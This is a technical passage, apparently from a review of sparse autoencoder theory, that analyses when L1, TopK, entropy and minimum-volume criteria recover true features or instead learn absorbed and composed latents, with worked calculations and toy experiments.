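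*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes absorption in hierarchies as a partial minimum, where training can get stuck because changing the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't help. In the two-feature problem under L1, absorption is the global minimum, so a better optimizer would only find it more reliably. There is also no critical penalty like the one *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives for a different event, in which one parent atom replaces the atoms of several children. Training may not reach the global minimum when there are many features, and it did not in Plascencia's own experiments with 256 features.

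If the features are not perpendicular, the joint sample costs √(2 + 2c) with its own atom, where c is the features' cosine similarity. The saving is 0.52 for c = 0.1 and 0.66 for c = −0.1. It is larger when c is negative because part of each feature cancels in the sum.

If the strengths vary, a sample aA + bB costs a + b·tan(φ/2), which still falls as the second atom tilts towards the parent. The atoms A + cB that fit the data exactly are those with c at least ρ, the largest ratio of b to a. Of these, the most heavily composed, A + ρB, therefore has the lowest L1 cost. If the child can be up to three times as strong as the parent, the atom tilts about 18 degrees from B, and the child's share of the cost drops by 28 percent.

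A few extreme samples would not really keep the atom from moving, though, because a lower penalty on all the other samples can outweigh a small error on these few. The same tradeoff arises when the child sometimes fires without any parent.

### A child that also fires alone

If B sometimes occurs alone, nonnegative codes can't fit the data exactly with a tilted atom. An SAE doesn't need an exact fit, so the possible tilt depends on how much error the training objective allows. Let δ now be the angle in radians by which the second atom tilts from B towards A, with the first atom held at A.

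On joint samples, L1 falls from 2 to about 2 − δ, which saves λδ. On samples of B alone, the nearest point that the tilted atom can reach is a distance sin δ ≈ δ away, which adds ½δ² to the loss. Weighting each by its probability gives an expected change of

−λδ · P(both) + ½δ² · P(B alone).

This is smallest at

δ ≈ λ · P(both) / P(B alone).

The slight shortening of the activations scales both terms by the same factor, 1 − λ, so to this order it drops out.

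The saving is proportional to δ and the error to δ², so the best tilt is never exactly zero. Solitary samples make it small without removing it. If the child fires alone as often as with its parent, the tilt is λ radians, about half a degree for λ = 0.01, and nobody would notice it in practice. The formula assumes a small angle. For larger tilts, with λ still small, the minimum satisfies

λ · P(both) / P(B alone) = sin δ · cos δ · (1 + sin δ).

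The right-hand side reaches 0.854 at 45 degrees. If the left-hand side exceeds that, the parent's latent switches off completely on joint samples. The table gives results for λ = 0.01, with a parent that often fires alone. When the parent fires alone, its latent has a value of 0.99.

| Share of the child's firings without the parent | P(both) / P(child alone) | Small-angle formula | Tilt at the minimum | Parent's latent when both fire |
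|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6° | 0.6° | 0.98 |
| 10% | 9 | 5.2° | 4.8° | 0.91 |
| 5% | 19 | 10.9° | 9.5° | 0.82 |
| 2% | 49 | 28.1° | 22.6° | 0.58 |
| 1% | 99 | 56.7° | 45° | 0 |

The child's atom therefore stays nearly intact if the child often fires alone, but solitary firing gives almost no protection when it is rare. At this penalty, absorption is complete when the child fires alone less than about 1.2 percent as often as it fires with the parent. This threshold is proportional to λ, so if the penalty is ten times weaker, a tenth as many solitary samples are enough to prevent complete absorption. If both features fire at strength s instead of 1, the tilt, when small, is λ/s times the same ratio of probabilities, so the atom tilts further when the features are weak.

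This suggests that mistakes and odd contexts might matter in the spelling example. The token "short" always starts with "s", so the word's feature could fire alone only if the model represented the word without the spelling feature. If that happened on a few tokens in a thousand, it would change the minimum very little at λ = 0.01.

The parent's atom also tilts towards the child, by about λ · P(both) / P(A alone), so it hardly moves if the parent mostly fires alone. Both tilts occur even when A and B fire independently. In that case the ratio P(both) / P(B alone) is P(A) / (1 − P(A)), so a feature that fires on a quarter of the data tilts every other atom towards its own by λ/3 radians. With a weak penalty this is far too small to see, which is consistent with experiments that recover independent features without visible mixing.

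One run by Chanin and colleagues provides a partial check of the geometry. They trained an SAE on data in which a child feature fired without its parent 5 percent of the time. When both features fired, the child's latent had an activation of 1.05 and the parent's had 0.67. When the child fired alone, its latent had an activation of 0.95. All three values match the geometry for a tilt δ of 18 degrees, where 1/cos δ is 1.05, 1 − tan δ is 0.67 and cos δ is 0.95.

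The size of the tilt is harder to explain. At this frequency, the minimum would be at 18 degrees only if λ were about 0.02, but a penalty that strong would also lower the parent's solitary activation to 0.98, whereas it was 1.00 in the trained SAE. According to the paper, the run used the setting of the main toy experiment, whose L1 coefficient is 0.00003, which would put the minimum less than a tenth of a degree from B. Perhaps the run had not converged, since solitary samples are so rare and the penalty so weak that the loss pushes the atom very little in either direction. The formula gives the minimum of the loss, and a trained SAE can be some way from it.

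TopK autoencoders have no λ, but a tight limit on active latents has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives a theorem for two perpendicular features and an SAE that can activate only one latent per sample, with the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. Whenever the features sometimes fire together, the lowest squared error comes from latents that mix them. The calculation is short. With the atom for B tilted by δ, the squared error is 1 − sin 2δ on joint samples and sin² δ on samples of B alone, and the average is lowest at

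tan 2δ = 2 · P(both) / P(B alone).

If the two kinds of sample are equally common, the tilt is 32 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees under the L1 penalty in the table. This larger tilt has a different cause. The autoencoder can't use the second latent at all, so it mixes the features to reduce the error.

### A spare latent

An SAE with more latents than features can keep A and B and add a third atom, (A + B)/√2, without distorting either one. The L1 penalty is then √2 instead of 2 on joint samples, and still 1 on samples of either feature alone. Reconstruction stays exact, so samples where a feature fires alone don't prevent the SAE from learning the composed atom.

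The composed latent reduces the total sparsity penalty by about 0.59 · λ · P(both). This reduction depends on how often the two features fire together, not on how correlated they are. Two independent features that each fire on 20 percent of samples fire together on 4 percent, so composing them reduces the penalty more than composing a perfectly nested pair whose child fires on 1 percent.

What holds composition back is that the spare latent could do something else. In Till's example of two common features and one rare one, the alternative is the rare feature. Call it C, of length one and perpendicular to the others. Without a latent for C, each appearance adds ½ to the loss. A latent for C reduces that to λ − λ²/2, a gain of ½(1 − λ)². Counting the shortened activations, the composed latent gains (2 − √2)λ − λ²/2 on each joint sample. It wins if

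P(both) / P(C) > ½(1 − λ)² / [(2 − √2)λ − λ²/2].

The ratio has to exceed 84 for λ = 0.01 and 7.6 for λ = 0.1. Till's argument therefore holds at ratios that a large dictionary could plausibly reach. Feature frequencies may well differ by factors of hundreds, so a latent for the sum of two common features can be worth more than a latent for a rare feature. The comparison assumes that nothing else reconstructs C. If other atoms already cover part of it, as they may when features outnumber dimensions, a separate latent for C is worth less, and composition becomes the better option at a lower ratio.

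If B seldom fires alone, a third way to use three latents is the dictionary {A, (A + B)/√2, C}. This dictionary keeps the rare feature C and still encodes joint samples with the composed latent. It has no separate latent for B, so the SAE makes some error on the few samples where B fires alone.

Till assumed that the two common features co-occur in roughly fixed proportions, but a composed latent can lower the L1 penalty without that assumption. For a sample aA + bB, the composed atom can represent equal amounts of A and B, and the stronger feature's atom can represent the rest. This reduces the penalty by 0.59 times the smaller of a and b. L0 is unchanged because both codes use two latents, so using L1 as a stand-in for L0 changes the answer here.

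Adding more composed atoms lowers the sparsity penalty further, for example when the joint samples are spread evenly over all directions between A and B and the extra atoms are evenly spaced over the same range.

| Composed atoms between A and B | Average L1 above the straight-line distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 1.3% |

A cluster of latents for one pair in different proportions does lower the L1 penalty, as Till supposed, but the benefit of each added latent falls quickly. The first composed latent removes about four-fifths of the excess, and two more remove most of the small remainder. An SAE with many pairs to choose from would do better to give each common pair one composed latent before refining any of them. L1 is therefore a weak explanation for the very large clusters that Bricken and colleagues found, such as the hundred or more latents for "the", if each cluster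 refines a single pair. It is a better explanation if the latents combine "the" with a hundred different contexts.

### Independent latents as a rival criterion

If short routes are the problem, one might instead look for latents that carry separate pieces of information. A simple way to score this is to add up the entropies of the latents. The entropy of a latent that fires with probability p is

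H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

the average number of bits needed to record whether it fired. When several latents are recorded separately, the total is lowest if they are independent, and any overlap in what they report adds to it. Atomic features look like natural winners under such a rule, since "starts with S" and "short" seem to be two separate facts.

For the nested pair with P(A) = 0.25 and P(B) = 0.05, at fixed strengths, the absorbed code wins instead.

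| | Latent 1 fires | Latent 2 fires | Sum of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic code | 25% | 5% | 0.811 + 0.286 = 1.098 bits |
| Absorbed code | 20% | 5% | 0.722 + 0.286 = 1.008 bits |

Both codes contain the same information, because each distinguishes the same three cases: neither feature, the parent alone, or both. Recording the case directly takes 0.992 bits. The atomic code takes 1.0977 bits before rounding, an excess of 0.106, because it ignores that a firing child already implies a firing parent. The absorbed code has an excess of only 0.017 bits, because its latents never fire together, and independent latents this rare would seldom fire together either.

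The second latent has the same entropy in both codes, so we only need to compare H(P(A)) with H(P(A) − P(B)). Entropy rises with probability up to one half, so absorption lowers the sum for any parent that fires on less than half of the data, however rare the child is. If the parent fires more often, absorption can raise the sum. With P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.1, for example, the parent's latent has an entropy of 0.72 bits in the atomic code and 0.88 in the absorbed one. But the features of a sparse code are supposed to fire rarely, so this exception is not much use.

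Penalizing entropy improves on L1 when features are independent. The entropies of the atomic code's latents then add up to the joint entropy of the features, and no other code that keeps the same information can have a lower sum, even with more latents. If A and B fire independently at 25 and 5 percent, adding a latent for their joint occurrence, and letting the separate latents fire only when their features occur alone, raises the sum from 1.098 to 1.119 bits, although it would lower the L1 penalty.

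Separate latents lose their advantage when the features are correlated. In the last section's example, A fires alone on 20 percent of samples, B alone on 5 percent and both on 15 percent. Separate latents for A and B have a total entropy of 1.656 bits, compared with 1.618 bits for three latents representing A alone, B alone and the pair. The composed latent therefore scores better under the independence criterion, as it does under L1, even though each feature sometimes occurs without the other.

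## Data conditions that single out the atomic dictionary

### Pure samples

When a feature fires alone, the data vector points exactly along the feature's atom. Codes are separable if every feature has at least one such pure sample. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) notes that separability is the pure-pixel assumption of remote sensing (each material has a pixel that shows only that material) and the anchor-word assumption of topic modelling.

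Suppose r features have linearly independent atoms. If the data includes pure samples of every feature, the code cone fills the whole nonnegative orthant, the region where no activation is negative. By the cone criterion, any other dictionary of r atoms that reconstructs the data exactly must then have a wider cone than the atomic dictionary, as {A − εB, B − εA} does.

L1 and L0 also select the atomic dictionary in this setting. Because the atoms are independent, a rival's code for a mixed sample is the sum of its codes for the separate features. With unit atoms, the code for each feature at strength one has an L1 norm of at least 1, and exactly 1 only if the feature's own direction is an atom, so the rival's total can't be lower than the atomic dictionary's. A rival can't use fewer latents either, because the latents that fire on a sample with k features must reproduce each of those features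 separately, and fewer than k latents cannot span k independent directions.

So the composed latents of the last section required either some reconstruction error or a spare latent. An SAE usually has both, so it can still learn composed latents when the data are separable. With λ = 0.01, absorption was complete when the child fired alone in one percent of its firings, even though those samples, together with the ones where the parent fired alone, made the data separable.

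### Sufficiently scattered codes

Requiring pure samples of every feature is a strong condition. A weaker one is enough if we choose the dictionary by its volume instead of its sparsity.

First rescale each feature so that its activations have the same total over the data. Then consider the round cone of all vectors z with

z₁ + … + zᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) · ‖z‖.

It is centred on the direction (1, …, 1), and it is the largest such cone that fits inside the nonnegative orthant. It touches each face of the orthant along a single direction, where one activation is zero and all the others are equal. The codes are sufficiently scattered if

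1. the code cone contains this round cone, and
2. the faces zₖ = 0 are the only planes that touch the round cone and have all the codes on one side.

Fu and colleagues (2017) prove that this condition identifies a dictionary D with full column rank and entries of any sign. Among all exact factorizations with r atoms, nonnegative codes and a total activation of 1 for each latent, the one with the smallest det(DᵀD) has the true atoms. This determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the atoms, so it shrinks when the atoms become shorter or move closer together.

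In the proof, each latent's activation in any rival factorization is a weighted sum a·z of the true activations. This sum can't be negative anywhere in the code cone, so it can't be negative in the round cone, and the length of a is therefore at most the sum of its entries. The entries sum to 1 because the features and the latents all have a total activation of 1, so each a has length at most 1. The absolute value of the weight matrix's determinant is at most the product of these lengths, so it is also at most 1. The rival's volume is the true volume divided by this absolute value, so it can't be smaller than the true volume. The second part of the condition rules out ties.

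Fu and colleagues also tested the criterion on synthetic 200-by-200 matrices. They drew the codes uniformly between zero and one and set 35 percent of the entries to zero. With dense nonnegative dictionaries, ordinary nonnegative factorization recovered the codes with a mean squared error of 0.015 for five atoms and 0.040 for ten. The volume criterion had an error below 10⁻¹⁷ in both cases and did equally well on Gaussian dictionaries, which ordinary nonnegative factorization cannot represent. These tests had no noise and no planted correlations between features.

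The condition requires that, for any two features, each sometimes fires while the other is off. This is because the round cone includes the direction in which feature A is off and every other feature is equally strong, and the code cone can contain this direction only if each of the other features sometimes fires without A. One nested pair among a thousand features is therefore enough to violate the condition. For two features, the inequality z₁ + z₂ ≥ ‖z‖ describes the whole nonnegative quadrant, so the condition reduces to separability and both features need pure samples. Gillis and Rajkó note that checking the condition is NP-hard in general.

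### Three features that fire in pairs

Three is the smallest number of features for which codes can be sufficiently scattered without pure samples. Suppose that each sample has exactly two of the features A, B and C firing, and that all three pairs are equally common.

Dividing each code by its sum puts all the codes in an equilateral triangle. Pure samples lie at the corners, and samples in which only A and B fire lie on the side between the A and B corners. The round cone becomes the triangle's inscribed circle, which touches each side at its midpoint.

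If the two active features always have equal strength, the data consist of the three midpoints. Their triangle lies inside the circle, so the condition fails. The dictionary {A + B, A + C, B + C} fits these data with one active latent per sample instead of two. It also has a quarter of the atomic dictionary's volume, so the volume criterion selects the wrong dictionary too.

If the strengths vary, with the stronger feature up to ρ times as strong as the weaker one, each midpoint stretches into a segment. The six endpoints form a hexagon, which is the triangle with its corners cut off. The cut near corner A is 1/(1 + ρ) of the triangle's height from that corner, and the circle's nearest point is one third of the height away, so the hexagon contains the circle if ρ is at least 2. At exactly 2 the cuts touch the circle, which violates the second part of the condition, so each feature in a pair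 must sometimes be more than twice as strong as the other.

Extending the three cuts until they meet gives a rival triangle that points the other way. Its corners are the atom ρA + ρB − (ρ − 1)C and the two atoms obtained by swapping C with A or with B. The table compares this rival dictionary with the atomic one for perpendicular features of equal average strength.

| Largest ratio ρ | Rival atom (one of three) | Volume relative to atomic | L1 relative to atomic | Active latents on A + B |
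|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3A + 3B − C | 0.64 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 2 | 2A + 2B − C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3A + 3B − 2C | 1.56 | 1.17 | 3 |

At a ratio of 1.5, the rival is better by both volume and L1, but the atomic dictionary is better by number of active latents, since it needs only two.

L1 and volume switch at the same ratio because, for perpendicular features with equal total activation, the volume theorem also holds for L1, provided that the reconstruction is exact and there are only r latents. With unit atoms, the L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' total activations, and the volume is at most their product. If another dictionary had a sum no higher than the atomic dictionary's, its product would also be no higher, so its volume would be no larger than the atomic dictionary's, which the theorem rules out.

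This argument requires perpendicular features, and without them L1 is not guaranteed to favor the atoms. Suppose A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, C is perpendicular to both, and the ratios reach 2.2:1. The volume criterion still recovers the atoms because the rival's volume is 13 percent larger, but the rival's L1 is 1 percent lower. Sufficiently scattered data guarantee recovery under the volume criterion, but not with an L1 or TopK autoencoder.

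The theorem does not apply to the colour-and-shape data at fixed strengths, because the codes don't vary in all eight directions. Suppose instead that the strengths of colour and shape vary and have equal averages, that the five colours are equally common, and that the three shapes are too. A similar calculation shows that the codes are sufficiently scattered once the ratio of colour to shape strength ranges from below about 1:2.5 to above about 2.5:1. Minimum volume then recovers separate colours and shapes, even though no colour ever appears without a shape.

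Noise makes these thresholds less useful. Barbarino and colleagues point out that when the data only just satisfy the condition, an arbitrarily small error can move the minimum-volume solution far from the true one. They prove recovery under an expanded condition, in which the code cone must contain a larger round cone, cut off where it leaves the orthant. Their version fixes the sum of each sample's activations instead of the sum of each latent's. In the three-feature example, the permitted noise falls to zero as the largest ratio approaches 2:1 from above. Their general bound on the noise also shrinks in proportion to 1/r^(9/2), and r^(9/2) is about 3 × 10¹³ for a thousand features. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but we can conclude little from it about dictionaries of the size that people train on language models.

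### When the smallest dictionary is the composed one

Let A be a parent that sometimes fires alone, and B a child whose strength is never more than ρ times the parent's. The code cone is the wedge between A and A + ρB. The composed dictionary {A, A + ρB} fits this wedge exactly. Its codes are separable because samples where the parent fires alone are pure samples of the latent A, and samples where the child's strength is ρ times the parent's are pure samples of the latent A + ρB. The theorem therefore applies, and minimum volume is guaranteed to select this dictionary.

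The reduction in volume is easy to calculate. If the parent's activations add up to T_A and the child's to T_B, the composed dictionary has

1 − T_B / (ρT_A)

times the volume of the atomic one. When the parent fires on 25 percent of samples and the child on 5 percent, both at strength one, this is 0.8. Replacing L1 with a volume penalty would therefore not cure absorption in strictly nested data. Among dictionaries that fit the data exactly, the two criteria even agree on the composed atom, A + ρB.

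If B fires alone on even one sample, exact minimum volume returns the atom B, whereas the L1 optimum depends on how often such samples occur (see the table of tilts in the last section). Sensitivity to single samples is an advantage only when the data are clean, because one badly measured sample can also widen the cone.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition for L1 that doesn't assume a true dictionary. It applies to any local optimum of reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, when no encoder limits the codes. For two latents, the condition uses the second latent's activation, rescaled by subtracting its mean and dividing by the size of the lowest resulting value, so that "off" becomes −1. If θ is the angle between the two atoms, −cos θ must lie within the range of these rescaled values on the samples where the first latent is off.

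When the two latents are a parent and child, the child is off whenever the parent is, so its range is the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical, so a nested pair of latents is never stable under L1. If the child fires without the parent at more than its average activation, its range extends past zero and perpendicular atoms are allowed. Dorrell also shows that separable features can meet the condition, as can mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" when their atoms are perpendicular. The categories are stable at any angle if all of them are off together on at least half of the samples.

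The absorbed dictionary also passes this test, because its two latents never fire together. The slightly tilted atoms that minimise the loss when solitary samples are rare pass it too. Failing the test shows that a dictionary is not optimal for the data, but passing it is no evidence that the latents match the features.

### A condition that is both necessary and sufficient

The sufficiently scattered condition guarantees recovery, but the volume criterion might also succeed on some data that violate it. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues give an exact boundary for a different model, the nonnegative affine autoencoder:

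z = W₁x + b₁, with z ≥ 0, and x = W₂z + b₂.

The data are x = As, where the columns of the mixing matrix A are the atoms and the sources s are the feature activations. Subject to exact reconstruction of x, the autoencoder minimises the mean of ‖z‖² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where z is the vector of latents. The cost has no sparsity term. No rectifier cuts off negative values, so each latent is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant. Recovery means that each latent depends on only one source and every source has a latent.

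To state the condition, centre each source by subtracting its mean, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Then build the matrix

F = λG(AᵀA)G − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ,

where Σ is the covariance of the sources and G is a diagonal matrix. The entries of G are chosen so that each diagonal entry of F equals the square of that source's lowest centred value. If F is positive definite, the vectors y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid for more than two sources. The autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if the convex hull of the centred data contains this ellipse and the two touch only along the source axes. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points.

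*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) had already solved the case of perpendicular atoms of equal length. In that case, the off-diagonal entries of F are the negatives of the covariances, and λ drops out.

An example with two sources shows why correlation is not enough to predict the outcome. Let A and B have strengths 0, 1 or 2, with these joint probabilities:

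| Strengths (A, B) | Independent sources | Missing corner |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 14.1% | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), each | 9.4% | 25% |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2), each | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| (1, 1) | 6.2% | 0 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2), each | 9.4% | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 14.1% | 25% |

Each source has the same distribution in both data sets, and the sources are exactly uncorrelated in both. The mean strength is 1, so the lowest centred value is −1. With perpendicular unit atoms, F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 around the mean.

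The independent data fill a square of side 2, which contains the circle. In the other data set, A and B are never both off, so the hull lacks the corner where both are off. The new edge runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), 0.71 from the centre, and cuts through the circle, so the autoencoder mixes the sources.

Because A + B is at least 1 on every sample, a mixed latent can have activation A + B − 1 without going negative. Its mean square is 2.5, compared with a combined 3.5 for separate latents for A and B. The mixed latent can't replace both, since the decoder must still tell the sources apart. But when a small amount of it partly replaces them, the activity penalty falls in proportion to that amount, while the weight penalty rises only with its square, so a small enough amount of mixing always lowers the total penalty. On the independent data, the mixed latent would have to be A + B to stay nonnegative,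 and its mean square would be 5.5.

In their 2024 work, Dorrell and colleagues found the same sharp boundary numerically, where removing a single data point turned an unmixed optimum into a mixed one. Strong correlation does not prevent recovery if the corners are present. For example, the autoencoder recovers two binary features with perpendicular atoms that each fire on 10 percent of samples and fire together on 5 percent, which gives a correlation of 0.44.

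Almost any two sparse features are both off on some samples, so sparse data rarely lacks the corner that is missing in the example. A nested pair lacks a different corner, the one with the child on and the parent off. For binary features with perpendicular atoms, this makes the latent "parent minus child" worthwhile, which is the parent's latent in the absorbed dictionary. A penalty on squared activations and weights can therefore produce absorption without any sparsity penalty.

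The mixing matrix can prevent recovery or make it possible. Suppose the atoms have unit length and cosine similarity c, and λ is very small. The off-diagonal entry of F is then close to 1.75c in both data sets. The independent sources become mixed if |c| exceeds about 0.57. The sources with the missing corner are recovered if c is between about −0.57 and −0.29, because the pressure on the weights then opposes the pressure from the missing corner.

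Both data sets contain pure samples, so exact minimum volume would recover the atoms from either, regardless of the correlation. The affine autoencoder fails on one of them because it can subtract a constant, which the model x = Dz doesn't allow.

### Recovery with more features than dimensions

With more atoms than dimensions, det(DᵀD) is zero for every dictionary, so the volume criterion no longer distinguishes between them. Results for this case rely on sparsity and on strong assumptions about which features fire together.

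The uniqueness theorem by Peng and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that every set of K features occurs together with freely varying strengths. For 1,000 features and K = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. No data set could contain them all, so the theorem describes an ideal distribution.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N features are active, M dimensions are enough to recover the codes with high probability when M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). If the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied held 131,072 features, as many as the latents in their widest dictionary, and the constant were 1, the bound would allow about 67 active features per sample. The true constant could change this number considerably.

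This bound applies to recovering codes when the correct atoms are already known, so it doesn't establish whether training finds those atoms or composed ones. For an unknown dictionary, Klindt and colleagues rely on uniqueness theorems by Hillar, Sommer and others. They also point out that SAE encoders, which use one matrix multiplication and a rectifier, are too simple to achieve the best possible recovery.

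Even recovering the codes from a known dictionary requires its atoms to be sufficiently different. Nelson and colleagues mention one suitable condition, low mutual coherence, which means no two atoms have a high cosine similarity. They note that researchers know little about whether SAE dictionaries satisfy such conditions. A spare latent for A + B raises coherence, since its atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both A and B when those features are perpendicular. A limit on coherence could therefore exclude {A, B, A + B}, but it would also exclude a true dictionary in which some features happen to point in similar directions.

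*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder. The analysis assumes that features fire independently and with equal probability, and that no two atoms have a positive dot product. As the probability of firing approaches zero, the true atoms become the unique optimum for an SAE with as many latents as features. At ordinary sparsity, the recovered activations can be too small or vanish.

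In one example, two features have opposite atoms and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE returns 0.2 and 0. This reflects a loss of information more than a failure of the SAE, because the two features partly cancel in the data and every encoder receives only the difference.

Extreme sparsity helps in their theorem because it produces pure samples, in which only one feature is active. With 1,000 independent features that each fire on one sample in 10,000, about 95 percent of the nonzero samples are pure. If each feature fires on one sample in 100, so that ten are active on average, about 0.04 percent of samples are pure. The theorem describes the first case, whereas SAEs for language models typically use many latents on each token.

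Independence matters as much as sparsity. Making a parent and child both ten times rarer doesn't change the fraction of the child's firings that are solitary. If that fraction is zero, no level of sparsity will supply the missing pure samples.

### Features in fixed proportion

Suppose that B always fires at exactly k times the strength of A. Every sample then contains the pair only as a(A + kB), where a is the strength of A. For any vector v, the features A + kv and B − v would have produced the same data, because

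(A + kv) + k(B − v) = A + kB.

A criterion that uses only the activations receives the same input in all these cases, so it must give the same answer and can be right about A and B in at most one of them. This holds for L1, L0, volume, entropy and any other criterion of this kind, and more data from the same source wouldn't help.

When two features A and B fire in nearly fixed proportions, only the small deviations from those proportions provide information for separating them. If B's strength varies between 0.95 and 1.05 times A's, and neither fires without the other, the smallest dictionary for the pair is {A + 0.95B, A + 1.05B}. If A and B are perpendicular and have length one, these atoms are about 3 degrees apart, and both point almost exactly along A + B.

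We need evidence from outside these activations to separate the pair. Inputs from another source might break the proportion, or an intervention might show that the rest of the network responds differently to A and B.

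## Synthetic experiments on sparsity and co-occurrence

The calculations so far give the dictionary that minimizes a given loss, but training can end at a different one. With synthetic data, experimenters can check which dictionary training reaches, because they chose the features and can compare each learned atom with them.

### Two colours and two shapes in two dimensions

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an early test of Till's argument. Each sample combines one of two colours with one of two shapes, and all four pairs are equally common. A small neural network is trained to compress the four features into two hidden dimensions and then restore them. The SAE receives only the two hidden values.

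The network placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis (C and −C) and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis (S and −S). This works because the two colours never occur together, and neither do the two shapes. The four colour-shape pairs lie on the diagonals between the axes.

Anders and colleagues drew the strength of each feature uniformly between 0 and 1. In one data set, the colour and shape in a sample always had the same strength, so the samples lay on the two diagonals. In the other, the strengths were independent, so the samples filled a square evenly. The training loss was each sample's squared error divided by its squared length, plus λ times L1. They tried five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and five values of λ from 0.01 to 1, and trained each SAE on 128 million samples. They don't give the number of latents, but their reference to "the four features"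 that the SAE found suggests there were four.

With equal strengths, all five runs at one setting learned composed atoms, and only one run had any atom on a true feature. Other settings didn't fix this. With independent strengths, the atoms lined up with the diagonals more cleanly at almost every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found the true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed pairs.

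Next, the experimenters made 75 percent of the samples contain just one feature. More of the lowest-loss runs then recovered the true features, but many still did not, and neither the learning rate nor λ had a consistent effect.

Lawrence Chan argued in the comments that the diagonals were the natural directions of the first data set because they give a lower L1. Evan Anders conceded the objection and wished he had gone straight to the second data set. After another month of work, he doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study composition.

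In both data sets, the two hidden coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the variance is the same in every direction. Chan was therefore wrong to also argue that the diagonals were the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, but the L1 argument doesn't depend on that claim.

### Which dictionary is cheaper

With independent strengths, a dictionary of pairs would fail if the four features had linearly independent directions, as shown earlier. The compression into two dimensions removes this obstacle. Since the second shape is −S, the atom for the first colour with the second shape points along C − S, and

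2C + S = 1.5(C + S) + 0.5(C − S).

The surplus colour is no longer a problem because the two opposite shapes cancel. Both dictionaries can therefore reconstruct every sample exactly, and an SAE encoder can compute either code by using the atoms as its weights.

With unit atoms, the L1 penalty for a sample with strengths a and b is a + b in the atomic dictionary. In the composed dictionary, the sample's two activations are (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which add up to √2 times the larger strength. The larger of two independent uniform strengths averages 2/3, so the average penalty is 0.943 in the composed dictionary and 1 in the atomic one.

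| Samples | Average L1, atomic | Average L1, composed |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, independent strengths | 1 | 0.943 |
| Two features, equal strengths | 1 | 0.707 |
| One feature | 0.5 | 0.707 |

The composed dictionary has about 6 percent lower loss on the second data set and 29 percent lower loss on the first, so the SAEs that learned pairs from independent strengths were minimising their loss correctly. L0 favours neither dictionary when strengths are independent, because both use two latents per sample.

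Single-feature samples favor the atomic dictionary, because the composed one needs two latents for each of them. If p is the share of such samples, the atomic dictionary becomes cheaper when

0.207p > 0.057(1 − p),

or when p exceeds about 22 percent. With equal strengths, the saving on pairs is larger and the threshold is about 59 percent. These figures assume exact reconstruction, which is the limit of a weak penalty. Allowing ideal codes to shrink under λ = 0.3 leaves the first threshold near 22 percent.

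At 75 percent, the atomic dictionary has a much lower L1 penalty in both cases. With independent strengths, its average penalty is 0.625, compared with 0.766 for the composed dictionary. The composed atoms in this experiment therefore resulted from failures of training, not from the L1 penalty.

### Why training can miss the cheaper dictionary

Till noticed the same problem in the first data set. The atoms there should point exactly along the diagonals at any λ, but few of the trained SAEs came close. He had worried that the loss rewards the wrong dictionary, and these SAEs also failed to find the dictionary that the loss rewards. He suspected that training gets stuck in local minima when there are so few dimensions and parameters. Anders had preliminary results in which training got stuck less often with larger dictionaries.

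We can see some of the obstacles by rotating all four atoms together from the feature axes to the diagonals. The table gives the average L1 for independent strengths.

| Share of single-feature samples | 0° (atomic) | 22.5° | 45° (composed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.943 |
| 30% | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.734 | 0.766 |

With no single-feature samples, the cost falls all the way to the diagonals, but it falls very slowly at first because its slope at 0° is exactly zero. An SAE that starts near the true features with a weak penalty may therefore stay there, which would fit the few low-λ runs that found those features.

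When 30 percent of samples contain a single feature, the atomic dictionary has a lower loss than the diagonals, but the loss halfway between them is higher than at either end. An SAE that reaches the diagonals early therefore can't rotate back to the atoms without first increasing its loss. This barrier lasts until single-feature samples make up 4/7 of the data (about 57 percent). It is gone at 75 percent, so the failures there need another explanation. There may be obstacles that this simple rotation leaves out, since the atoms don't have to move together and the encoder also has to change as they move.

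Anders and colleagues were surprised that the composed pairs were cleaner with independent strengths, even though the saving is only a fifth as large. The encoder may also explain this result. Each latent's rectifier puts a crease in the reconstruction along the line where that latent switches on. If the data fill the whole square, another latent has to cancel the crease. With four latents and no encoder biases, exact reconstruction then requires two pairs of opposite atoms. If the data lie only on the diagonals, the creases can fall in the empty space between them. Each atom can then point anywhere within 45 degrees of its own axis without causing any error, wherever the others point, so only the L1 penalty lines up the four atoms.

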